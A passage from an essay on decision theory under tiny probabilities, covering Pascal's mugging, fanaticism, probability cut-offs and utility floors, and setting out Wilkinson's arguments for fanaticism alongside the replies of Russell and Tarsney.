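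Pascal would have kept his £2 if he had ignored probabilities below one in a million, but a floor on utility might not have stopped him from paying. Even if no disaster could count for more than the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today, a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing one that bad would be worth eight millionths of a life. On the same assumption about the length of a life, that is almost four hours, which is reasonable value for £2. Under stochastic dominance, Pascal may refuse if his background uncertainty is about a billion lives wide, the cautious figure that Tarsney suggests. If £2 could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, he would have to buy the pint only if the probability reached roughly one in a trillion.

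The mugger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes affects the risk of extinction. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put some future politician in an aggressive mood, so the risks balance out. The mugger answers that there is no reason the risks should balance exactly, and any difference between them will outweigh the price of the groceries.

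A cut-off for tiny probabilities is appealing because nobody can live by weighing every remote chance of catastrophe, but the ignored risks could still add up across a population. If 8 billion people each made ten choices a day, and each choice carried an independent one in a quadrillion chance of ending humanity, the total risk would be about 3% a year. A rule that let everyone ignore their own share would leave that risk unchanged, even though each person would be right that their own choices hardly mattered.

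### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks people should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. Most of the arguments concern a donor who can either save one person from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of creating a vast number of happy lives. Wilkinson gives little weight to the intuition that funding the research is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

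The students in the electric-shock study made the opposite mistake by giving a small probability too much weight. Poor intuitions about small probabilities therefore don't favour fanaticism over its rivals, but they make it harder to reject a theory just because its advice sounds crazy.

Wilkinson's positive case begins with a sequence like Beckstead and Thomas's, and then turns to scale. If a person prefers option A to option B, it seems that they should still prefer A when every payoff in both options is a million times larger. Wilkinson calls this Scale Independence, and a floor violates it. With a floor of minus a million, losing 1 for certain is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000, since the expected losses are 1 and 10. If both losses are multiplied by a million, the preference reverses, because the certain loss counts as a million and the gamble's expected loss is only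 1,000.

A cut-off can satisfy Scale Independence, but only by being absurdly sensitive to probability. However small a difference we pick, some two probabilities must be closer together than that, yet no loss at the lower one, however large, is worse than even a tiny loss at the higher one.

Both points apply to losses as well as gains if the losses are deaths, or years of suffering spread over many people. Scale Independence is harder to defend for one person's suffering, because it requires each additional day of torture to count as much as the first, which some people would reject. The premise also assumes that value adds up without limit, so someone who already believes there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be has little reason to accept it.

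Another argument concerns the distant past. Wilkinson's principle of Background Independence says that if A is better than B, it should stay better when the same fixed outcome, such as whatever happened in ancient Egypt, is added to both:

$$A \succ B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad A+b \succ B+b.$$

A floor on the world's total value also makes decisions depend on events that people cannot change. If ancient Egypt had been terrible enough to bring the total almost to the floor, a new disaster today would hardly count. People should not have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do now.

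Wilkinson's strongest argument combines this principle with stochastic dominance. Suppose Ana is not a fanatic, and would rather run a tiny risk of an enormous loss than lose 1 unit for certain. Archaeologists know little about life in the ancient Indus Valley. If Ana is uncertain enough about how good or bad it was, losing the 1 unit can stochastically dominate running the risk, for the reason Tarsney discovered, so she should accept the certain loss. But she also knows that if she learned how good or bad life there was, she would go back to preferring the risk, whatever the answer. It seems absurd for her to keep preferring the certain loss when she knows that learning the truth would reverse her preference.

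This argument applies to losses only if the background could be either extremely good or extremely bad. Someone who thinks that suffering has no limit but happiness does can therefore reject it, but those are exactly the utilities that make basilisk threats so troubling.

Monton argues that people live only once, and too briefly for one enormous success to make up for a long series of near-certain losses. Wilkinson answers that so many people make moral decisions that the average result of all their gambles may be close to the expected value. But Wilkinson concedes that Monton's argument is quite reasonable for someone thinking only about their own life, and the popular basilisk argument is aimed at such a person.

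### The case against the arguments for fanaticism

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that some of these principles cause problems when applied more widely. One such extension is Separability, which applies Background Independence to unaffected things that are also uncertain. Anyone who accepts Separability, and agrees that a much higher chance of many more deaths is worse than a lower chance of fewer, must be a fanatic about deaths. Russell states the result for happy lives, but the same proof works for deaths.

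However, Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the numbers matter. Consider a disaster $W$ whose death toll follows the St Petersburg game. Two other disasters, $X$ and $Y$, also depend on an extra coin:

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| $X$ if the extra coin lands heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X$ if the extra coin lands tails | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| $Y$ if the extra coin lands heads | 3 | 7 | 15 |
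| $Y$ if the extra coin lands tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X+Y$, whichever way the extra coin lands | 4 | 8 | 16 |

$X$ has a 1/2 chance of one death, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. $W$ has the same probabilities but one more death in each outcome, so it is worse than $X$. $W$ is worse than $Y$ for the same reason. By Separability, $W$ on Earth and another $W$ in a distant galaxy must be worse than $X$ on Earth and $Y$ in that galaxy. But the table shows that $X$ and $Y$ together always kill exactly as many people as two copies of $W$.

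A defender of fanaticism can limit Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which avoids the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to believe only the limited version, since the thought that distant events don't matter supports the unlimited version equally well. This is a fair criticism of the argument, but it doesn't show that the limited version is false. It also doesn't affect the argument about the accident that becomes ten times deadlier at each step, which needs no assumptions about distant galaxies.

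Russell finds a similar problem with the principle behind the Indus Valley argument. Under this principle, a person who would not prefer A to B after learning any possible answer to a question should not prefer A to B now. The problem arises with two separate St Petersburg games played for losses, where every loss in the second is reduced by 1 unit. The second game is better because it has the same probabilities and smaller losses. But once the first game's result is known, it is a finite loss, and someone who maximises expected value would rather accept it than play the second game, whose expected loss is infinite. By the principle, they should not prefer the second game beforehand. Together with stochastic dominance, the general principle is therefore incompatible with fanaticism, although Wilkinson uses it to support fanaticism.

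Russell finds neither argument for fanaticism persuasive, but does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. All the remaining consistent views are strange. One gives each galaxy its own limits on value, so that improving one galaxy can never compensate for a large enough loss in another. This view satisfies Separability and stochastic dominance and avoids fanaticism, but it brings back indifference to further harm near the floor.

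### Refusing without forbidding

People who reject fanaticism may mean that nobody has to accept a certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a much greater one, or that doing so is always a mistake. In *Against anti‐fanaticism*, Tarsney (2024) argues that the second, stronger claim is untenable in its fully general form because it conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences should not run in a circle, an option that gives a better result in every case is better, and any outcome could be improved or made worse. The argument also supports a weak form of fanaticism.

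In the last column of the table, stochastic dominance allows a person to ignore a one-in-a-billion threat of losing a trillion, but it also allows them to give in. In this case, it therefore doesn't support telling a frightened friend that contributing would be a mistake. That stronger claim requires a floor or a cut-off, with the problems those bring, or an objection to the probabilities themselves.
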